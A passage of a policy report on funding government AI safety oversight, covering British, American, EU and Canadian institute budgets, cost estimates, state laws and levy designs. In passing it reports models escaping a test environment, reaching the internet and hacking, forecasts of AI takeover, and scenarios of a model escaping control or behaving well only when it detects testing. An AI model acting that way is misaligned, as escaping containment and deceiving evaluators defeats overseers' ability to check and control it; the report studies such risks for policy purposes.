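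These figures are a government plan, not an advance appropriation, so Parliament still votes on the money every year. DSIT says its actual spending may differ from the figures, and it keeps the power to move money between years and to cut work that disappoints. But British governments rarely lose a budget vote, so the institute can hire people on three-year contracts with some confidence that it will be able to pay them.

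### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the US centre as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since taken its present name because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Congress has never passed a law to establish it, as FedScoop reported in June 2026, so a commerce secretary can change its name and duties.

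For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre but did not guarantee the full amount. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. IFP therefore estimates the centre's working budget for 2026 at about $15 million. If nothing replaces the loan, the centre will have a third less in 2027.

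The White House asked for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, with $11 million as a base and $16 million to test new models faster and assess Chinese ones. Officials drew up that request before Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its 2027 bill lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre. Until Congress finishes the bills, the stopgap law funds the centre at roughly last year's rate.

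In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Even if the science committee's bill becomes law, Congress will have to appropriate the money separately.

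The commerce secretary could raise the centre's budget without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70 per cent of its $1.1 billion main research account. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would take just under a tenth of that discretionary money, leaving less for NIST's other laboratories.

The United States also spends more than the $10 million. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an executive order under which the National Security Agency leads voluntary tests of new models' ability to mount cyberattacks. The agency's budget is secret, so outsiders cannot add the cost of those tests to the total.

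### Who the centre answers to

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

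The centre shows other signs of trouble that are easier to check. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results. Its web page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June.

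The silence weakens the centre's case for a larger budget because a congressional committee can judge a testing programme only by its reports, whereas it can count stockpiled masks or telescopes. Opponents of the $27 million can now ask what the last $10 million produced.

### The European Union and Canada

The EU's AI Office both regulates AI and tests models. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which since August 2026 has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU's AI Act. The office had more than a hundred staff by 2025 and has budgeted about €9 million for outside firms to help it test models for dangers such as loss of control. Its money comes from the Commission's ordinary budgets, which must fit within spending limits that EU governments set for seven years at a time. The present limits run out in 2027. Large online platforms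 pay a yearly fee for their supervision under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, included no such fee for model developers.

Canada's 2024 federal budget promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened that November. That is about US$7 million a year, not far below the American centre's appropriation, though Canada has about an eighth of the US population.

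### How much would be enough?

IFP made the most detailed estimate of what the American centre needs. It took the duties that the White House had given the centre in its 2025 AI Action Plan, worked out how many people each would need, and checked the numbers against Britain's institute and private testing organisations. Doing everything in the plan would cost about $84 million a year:

| Task | Cost per year |
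|---|---|
| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and following developments at home and abroad | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | about $32 million |

A smaller version would cost $26 million, close to the White House's request for 2027. It would test new models for the most serious dangers but could do little to prepare for incidents. For example, it could do little to help build a network for banks and utilities to warn one another of AI-enabled attacks.

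The $84 million could easily be too low. IFP sets computing at 8 per cent of staff costs and overheads, or roughly $6 million, but testing gets more expensive as models take on longer tasks. IFP also assumes that most tests will last for many years, which is optimistic given that Mythos and GPT-5.5 surprised the government within a year of the plan IFP was costing. The estimate could also be biased upwards, because IFP favours a larger centre and consulted testing organisations that could win some of the contracts.

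If the United States gave its centre the same share of the government's budget as Britain does, it would spend about $350 million a year, not the $850 million IFP calculates. Britain's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of its total public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, and the $350 million is the same share of a $7 trillion federal budget. That is still 35 times what Congress appropriated.

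Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, gives a reason to spend early that does not depend on these figures. A government cannot build expertise in days or months, so if it waits for a serious incident before hiring, it will have to regulate in a hurry with people who do not understand the technology. He cites the administration's use of export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw a new model, Fable 5. Trained staff, like the sea walls and vaccine factories that other hazards require, take time to put in place.

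### What the bills say about money

The most specific funding clause is in the draft Great American AI Act by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to hire licensed auditors themselves. The centre would leave NIST, gain rulemaking power, and be able to pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale.

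In July Trahan and Obernolte replaced the draft's safety provisions with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Critics thought the bill did too little to build the agency that would enforce it, as in the essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

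Two stronger proposals have joined it: the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Each of the three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their powers and deadlines but not their budgets. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise evaluations, civil penalties and emergency powers but name no sum in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

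The bills would still cost taxpayers different amounts. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check the companies' models, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Ten evaluators in each of five companies would cost $17.5 million a year at IFP's rate, more than the centre's whole appropriation. Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so the government would have to recruit the evaluators well before it could use them. The White House's budget request for fiscal 2028, normally due in February 2027, is the first that could include money for them.

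The main American and British sums have very different legal standing:

| Sum | Years | Status |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million | 2025–26 | Planned budget for Britain's institute |
| £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Government plan; Parliament votes yearly |
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated for the US centre |
| $10 million in total | Fiscal 2025–2026 | Loan to the US centre |
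| $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested by the White House |
| $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorisation in a House bill, not law |
| $100 million a year | 2027–2029 | Authorisation in a discussion draft, not law |
| $84 million a year | Any | IFP's estimate of need |

### State laws

American states have written safety laws for frontier developers but committed little money of their own. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but only if the legislature appropriates the money. Developers can meet the publishing requirement with little effort. Bullock notes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met it with a bare, general document.

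Illinois will require independent audits, which developers will pay for. Bullock expects a race to the bottom, because auditors will compete for customers by being lenient and the state has no explicit power to write rules for auditors.

New York comes closest to making the industry pay for its regulator. Its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places oversight in a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which covers most of its costs by billing the banks and insurers it supervises. The act appears to let the department bill large frontier developers for the new office in the same way. The legislature would still control how much the office may spend, because it approves the department's spending in the state budget each year.

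## Which funding designs would work for advanced AI?

New York can bill AI developers for their own oversight because advanced AI, unlike an asteroid or an earthquake, has makers. AI also differs from the four older hazards in how fast the danger changes and how long a defence against it lasts. Some of these differences make preparedness easier to fund, and others weaken funding designs that have worked for decades.

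### How AI differs from the older hazards

Engineers who write building codes can assume that an earthquake fault will behave in the next century much as it did in the last. But the chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe depends on what models can do, who uses them and how good the safeguards are, all of which can change within a year. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) report in *Radical Optionality* that engineers at some leading companies already use AI to write most of the code for their next models, which could speed up progress further. They also warn that institutions tend to underestimate steady, rapid growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the solar power industry would level off or shrink, while it kept growing by about 25 per cent a year. A treasury that sets each AI budget a few per cent above the last could make the same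 mistake.

The dangers of advanced AI are more varied than those of a pandemic. Wasil points out in *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* that every pandemic involves a biological agent, whereas AI could help a terrorist build a weapon, give a foreign government an advantage or escape its developer's control. Scientists understand viruses better than they understand frontier models, and private companies build the strongest models without the controls that apply to dangerous biological research.

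Defences against AI go out of date quickly. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, and the governor vetoed it. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock estimate that the law would have been nearly obsolete within a year. Tests written for last year's models also go out of date, so AI preparedness is more like replacing expired masks, which needs regular funding, than strengthening school buildings, which is mostly a one-time expense.

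AI incidents are already frequent. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington national security think tank CNAS, argued that a wait-and-see approach would fail for many AI dangers because defences take time to develop. Eight months later, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and started hacking. CNAS calls this the first publicly known incident of its kind. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders, citing a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" over the summer.

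AI may never have a long period without harmful incidents, which would remove one reason budgets shrink. But FEMA cancelled the BRIC grants after a year with 27 disasters that each caused at least $1 billion in damage, so frequent harm does not by itself protect a programme. Small incidents can also mislead, because a government would learn little about the worst escape from a run of escapes that did little damage.

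Preparedness for advanced AI is in some respects easier to fund than earthquake preparedness. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they are rich enough to pay for oversight. Testers can also measure what a model can do before its release, whereas seismologists cannot measure how close a fault is to slipping.

### Three years or several decades

Some people close to the technology expect the worst danger soon. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Winter and Bullock assume only "a real possibility" that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton,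 argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will unfold over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work.

These forecasts describe different events, so a minister cannot simply average them. A takeover might come before most firms have adopted AI, and a slow economic change might bring no catastrophe.

Tying a budget to a forecast date is risky, as Parkfield showed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. He was predicting what AI could do, not that an attack would happen. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), tests in 2025 could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 could help novices make biological weapons. But a legislator who had voted for money because of the date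 might see no attack and conclude that the warning was false.

The arrival date matters less when the budget is small. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $500 billion, like the disaster in the earlier examples, and the government is considering the $84 million centre that IFP recommends. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the expected annual loss is $5 billion, and the centre pays for itself by preventing 1.7 per cent of it. At 0.1 per cent, it has to prevent 17 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million, so the centre cannot pay for itself on this danger alone. Someone who expects slow change could still accept 0.1 per cent and support the centre. A sceptic who rejects it on these figures has to be confident that the chance is very low or that the centre would achieve very little.

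### What to buy while the danger is unclear

Winter and Bullock want governments to start building the ability to regulate AI but hold off on heavy regulation, an approach they call "radical optionality". Governments would collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, help companies guard against theft and hire more experts than current rules require. Taxpayers, rather than companies, would bear most of the cost. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor dropped would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department an email every few months.

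Their main reason is that they expect a capable institution to take years to build. New York's experience supports this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state announced its AI office's first full-time employee nine months later (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on this capacity. They reason that even a 5 per cent chance of a measure being useful would justify its cost many times over. But this argument supports every measure with a small chance of helping, so a minister cannot use it to decide which to fund or when to stop. Nordhaus made a similar point about asteroids, that the size of a danger does not show how much of it money can remove. The disagreement has little practical effect yet,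 because governments would run out of people to hire before they had to decide when to stop spending. Private pay can exceed a government salary by orders of magnitude.

Wasil and colleagues examine three emergency scenarios: a model that escapes control after AI speeds up AI research, a foreign power that steals a model, and a user who bypasses a model's safeguards to make a biological weapon. For each, they describe how the federal government might detect the threat, how it could respond and where it would fail. They recommend an emergency unit, regular interviews with developers' staff, inspectors stationed inside companies as they are in nuclear plants, written response plans, and drills.

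Most of this is cheap. Keeping two experts on a hotline at all hours takes about ten people, or $3.5 million a year at IFP's rate. The danger is that officials could prepare only for the scenarios on the list, as Britain did with influenza. Wasil and colleagues chose scenarios that were plausible rather than certain, and drills can reveal gaps, but a government will avoid Britain's mistake only if it revises the list.

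Narayanan and Kapoor would put more weight on general resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks of any kind. That could include better-defended hospital computers, faster repair of software flaws and stronger disease surveillance. A government can justify such spending without any AI forecast, because it also protects against ordinary criminals and natural outbreaks. But it helps mostly after a model is already in the outside world. The OpenAI models escaped during testing, so somebody also has to check what happens inside the companies.

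The two programmes need different funding. Governments can require hospitals and software firms to pay for much of the resilience, but expert staff in government need a salary every year.

### Annual votes and longer settlements

Annual appropriations might work better for AI preparedness than they did for pandemic masks, because frequent AI incidents give legislators reasons to keep voting for the money. In principle, they also let a government move money quickly when a new danger appears. In practice, the American budget process is slower than AI development, since the request for fiscal 2027 predates the powerful models of spring 2026.

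Annual budget votes also tend to favour whichever hazard has most recently alarmed people. Most of the publicised incidents of 2026 involved hacking, so legislators may pay for cybersecurity tests and neglect biological weapons, much as fear of terrorism drew money away from flood defences after 2001. An agency can resist this only if it has enough money to keep testing for dangers that are not in the news.

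FAS calls the American centre's present funding precarious and proposes a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, a five-year authorisation, yearly reports to Congress, and a GAO review after three years. Multi-year funding would let the centre offer researchers several years of work, as Britain's institute can. NASA's experience suggests that a separate budget line makes cuts easier to see but does not prevent them.

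A flat multi-year budget can lose value faster for AI than for other hazards. Suppose the cost of testing a model thoroughly rises by half each year because models take on longer tasks. After four years, each test would cost about five times as much, and the same budget would pay for a fifth as many. Britain's plan of £60 million a year has this weakness. An AI budget should set a minimum for several years and let ministers add to it.

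Multi-year or advance funding suits equipment that takes a long time to build. FAS estimates that a larger American centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Part of the set-up money would pay for computers secure enough to hold a company's model and keep a hostile state from stealing it. FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters. The security takes longest, and FAS recommended planning it immediately, in the hope of reaching full strength by early 2027.

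### A fund with many claimants

A dedicated fund would protect AI preparedness from the general budget, but people have already proposed many other uses for AI taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation. Ramzanali wants such taxes to pay for public services, make data centres cover the costs they impose on their neighbours, and discourage layoffs. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by technology firms, to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. The paper separately argues that a tax on the sector could give oversight a steady income.

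These aims are reasonable, but a fund that served all of them would leave oversight competing with housing and retraining, which far more voters support. Turkey's phone tax shows what can happen when a government does not assign a tax's revenue to a named account. A small charge for oversight, kept in its own account and separate from any larger AI tax, would be easier to defend. Legislators should also require a minimum contribution from general taxes, or they may cut the existing oversight budget by whatever the charge raises. The US drug regulator, for example, can collect review fees only if Congress keeps the regulator's funding from general taxes above a set level.

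A fund can also hold a reserve, but cash alone would be of limited use in an AI emergency because trained staff take time to find. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom officials could call in. The fund could keep those experts ready by paying them a retainer and running a drill with them every year.

### A levy on frontier developers

A levy of 0.2 per cent on a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise $100 million. That one payment would cover IFP's $84 million centre and leave $16 million over. If the developer passed the whole charge on to its customers, someone with a $20 monthly subscription would pay 48 cents more a year.

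Income from the levy would fall if the industry shrank, but the danger might not, because models already released would still be in use and a developer in financial trouble might cut its safety staff first. The table assumes that the levy covers several developers and that oversight costs $84 million a year.

| Combined yearly revenue | Raised by a 0.2% levy | Rate needed to raise $84 million |
|---|---|---|
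| $100 billion | $200 million | 0.084% |
| $50 billion | $100 million | 0.168% |
| $20 billion | $40 million | 0.42% |

A legislature could keep the rate at 0.2 per cent and save the surplus. At $100 billion of revenue, the fund would save $116 million a year and hold two years' costs after about 18 months. The legislature could then lower the rate. If revenue later dropped to $20 billion and the legislature restored the 0.2 per cent rate, the fund's savings would cover the shortfall for nearly four years.

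Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, New York will instead require large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the actual cost of administering the law from 1 January 2027. The office's income therefore does not depend on the industry's revenue, but there are so few payers that the collapse of one would noticeably raise the others' bills. The section does not state what the shares are proportional to, so the department will have to decide.

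The penalties are weak. A developer that does not file its disclosure statement faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A developer that does not pay its bill owes only the bill plus a penalty of the same amount. The law also forbids developers to operate in the state without paying, which matters more if a court will enforce it. Federal action could also threaten the whole scheme. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the act a possible prime target for the administration's campaign against state AI laws.

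Choosing who pays is harder than choosing a rate. The act's reporting duties cover every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year pay the charge. Winter and Bullock expect thresholds based on computing alone to become obsolete quickly, as models trained with less computing become more capable. A rich developer that stayed under the computing threshold would owe New York nothing, however dangerous its models. Winter and Bullock prefer to let a regulator update the definition, though this would somewhat reduce democratic control.

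Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, since a model used only inside a company earns nothing directly and can still escape. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes fees that reflect the work involved, which depends on how many model families a company has, how much they change, what access the evaluators need and how complicated the assessment is. Under this proposal, a company with several powerful unreleased models would pay more than one that sells a single established product, though officials would have to verify what companies had built.

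### How the payers could take control

A body that depends on five companies for its income has reason to please them. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites two examples of industry-funded oversight: the fees American drug companies have paid since 1992 for the review of their products, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises company auditors. Under its proposal, AI companies would pay but could not choose their evaluator or influence the result. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the accounting board.

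Companies that pay fees to a regulator can still gain influence over it. Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and before each renewal the regulator negotiates performance targets with the industry. An AI levy would be less open to this influence if it had no expiry date and if the agency received the same sum whether it cleared a model or criticised it.

However, companies can influence their regulator without a levy. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Hashim is a critic, but the bill's circulation shows that developers already help to write the rules for taxpayer-funded oversight. A levy adds to their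 influence only if they can delay it, reduce it or attach conditions.

A levy on a few firms also creates organised opponents, as Superfund's taxes did. The low rate of 0.2 per cent should reduce opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic would also find it awkward to fight the levy because, according to Winter and Bullock, both have called for more government testing, which it would fund.

### Audits and other mandates

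A required audit makes developers pay to have their own models checked, much as utilities pay to test their grids. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline comes from the executive branch, so a president could drop it more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

Legislators may be able to pass a mandate only if it is mild. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends starting with modest rules, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed ones and that published plans at least hold developers to their own commitments. ARI replies that companies should not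 set their own standards and that audits must be compulsory and independent.

The solar storm standard suggests that a mild rule can improve if a regulator has the power to tighten it. New York's financial department can write further rules under the RAISE Act, whereas California's law gives its agency no such broad power. But New York's fines reach only $3 million for repeat violations, or 0.006 per cent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue. A developer would have more reason to comply if a failed audit could delay a release.

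Governments also need a public budget for work that audits cannot do, such as briefing ministers, staffing a hotline and examining models whose foreign developers ignore the rules. Winter and Bullock observe that even proposals that rely on private regulators need a capable government office to license them and remove the bad ones. A mandate can therefore cover the cost of most testing, while taxes or a levy pay for the people who judge the tests.

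### Money released by a trigger

With a trigger, legislators would set money aside now and let an agency spend it once a measurable sign appeared, such as a model passing a test of its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. This could spare legislators from arguing over forecasts. Wasil criticised the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI for requiring tests without saying what the government should do if a model failed one. Wasil and colleagues want agreed signs that would trigger response plans, and CNAS recommends contingency plans for faster action.

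As with the Dutch sea walls, the warning sign has to appear early enough for the government to prepare, and exponential growth makes this much harder. Suppose testers track the longest task that a model can finish unaided, and officials want a secure laboratory, which takes 18 months to build, ready before that length reaches 1,000 hours. If the length doubles every six months, it will grow eightfold during construction, so building has to start when it reaches 125 hours. If it doubles every three months, it will grow 64-fold, and building has to start at about 16 hours, or two working days. At that pace the government would do better to start building immediately.

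Legal definitions tend to rely on signs that appear too late. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A harmless escape would normally count only if it involved deception that bypassed the developer's controls and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A state that released emergency money based on such reports could miss the small escapes that give the most useful warning.

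Tests can also miss the warning sign. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a model can recognise when evaluators are testing it, so they no longer trust its good behaviour. Japan spent decades waiting for a warning sign of a great earthquake, though nobody had shown that such a sign would appear. A safer AI trigger would release money when any one of several signs appeared, including incidents and findings from unannounced inspections. False alarms would be tolerable if the money bought only staff and tests.

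Legislators are also tempted to divert money held until a trigger is met, as they were with Project BioShield's funds. A levy-funded reserve in a separate account would be harder for them to divert than an unspent appropriation.

Triggers based on economic damage are easier to measure but usually fund relief. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that models process, and fund jobs if AI caused mass unemployment. Official statistics can show that unemployment is rising, but not easily whether AI caused it. The trigger would be met only after the harm had begun, so the design suits compensation better than prevention.

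### The power to stop a model

Some campaigners think the legal power to stop a dangerous model matters more than the amount of money. In its September letter, ARI asks the Senate for enforceable standards set by the government, but not for a budget. Blocking a release costs the treasury almost nothing, while a testing centre that can only publish advice may have no effect, however well funded.

In August, ARI (2026) reported that the American government was already regularly preventing releases of AI models on criteria it had not specified. According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's MONITOR Act would in effect put this practice into law by requiring approval before release. Officials who cannot judge a model may block a safe one or approve a dangerous one, and the centre that would have to advise them has a budget of about $10 million a year.

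Winter and Bullock worry about abuse as well as error. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against political opponents, and they believe the administration misused existing powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Published test results would help courts and legislatures distinguish safety decisions from political ones. People who distrust the government therefore have a reason to fund its testers, provided the testers can publish their results.

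Legal power would also make a levy easier to collect. Drug companies accepted fees in 1992 partly because slow reviews were keeping their products off the market. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay $100 million a year under a 0.2 per cent levy. It would lose about as much if delaying a release by a few weeks cost it a tenth of one week's revenue. The developer would then have a commercial reason to want a well-staffed testing office, but also a reason to press that office for speed, so the law should set time limits for tests only after the testers have said how long they need.
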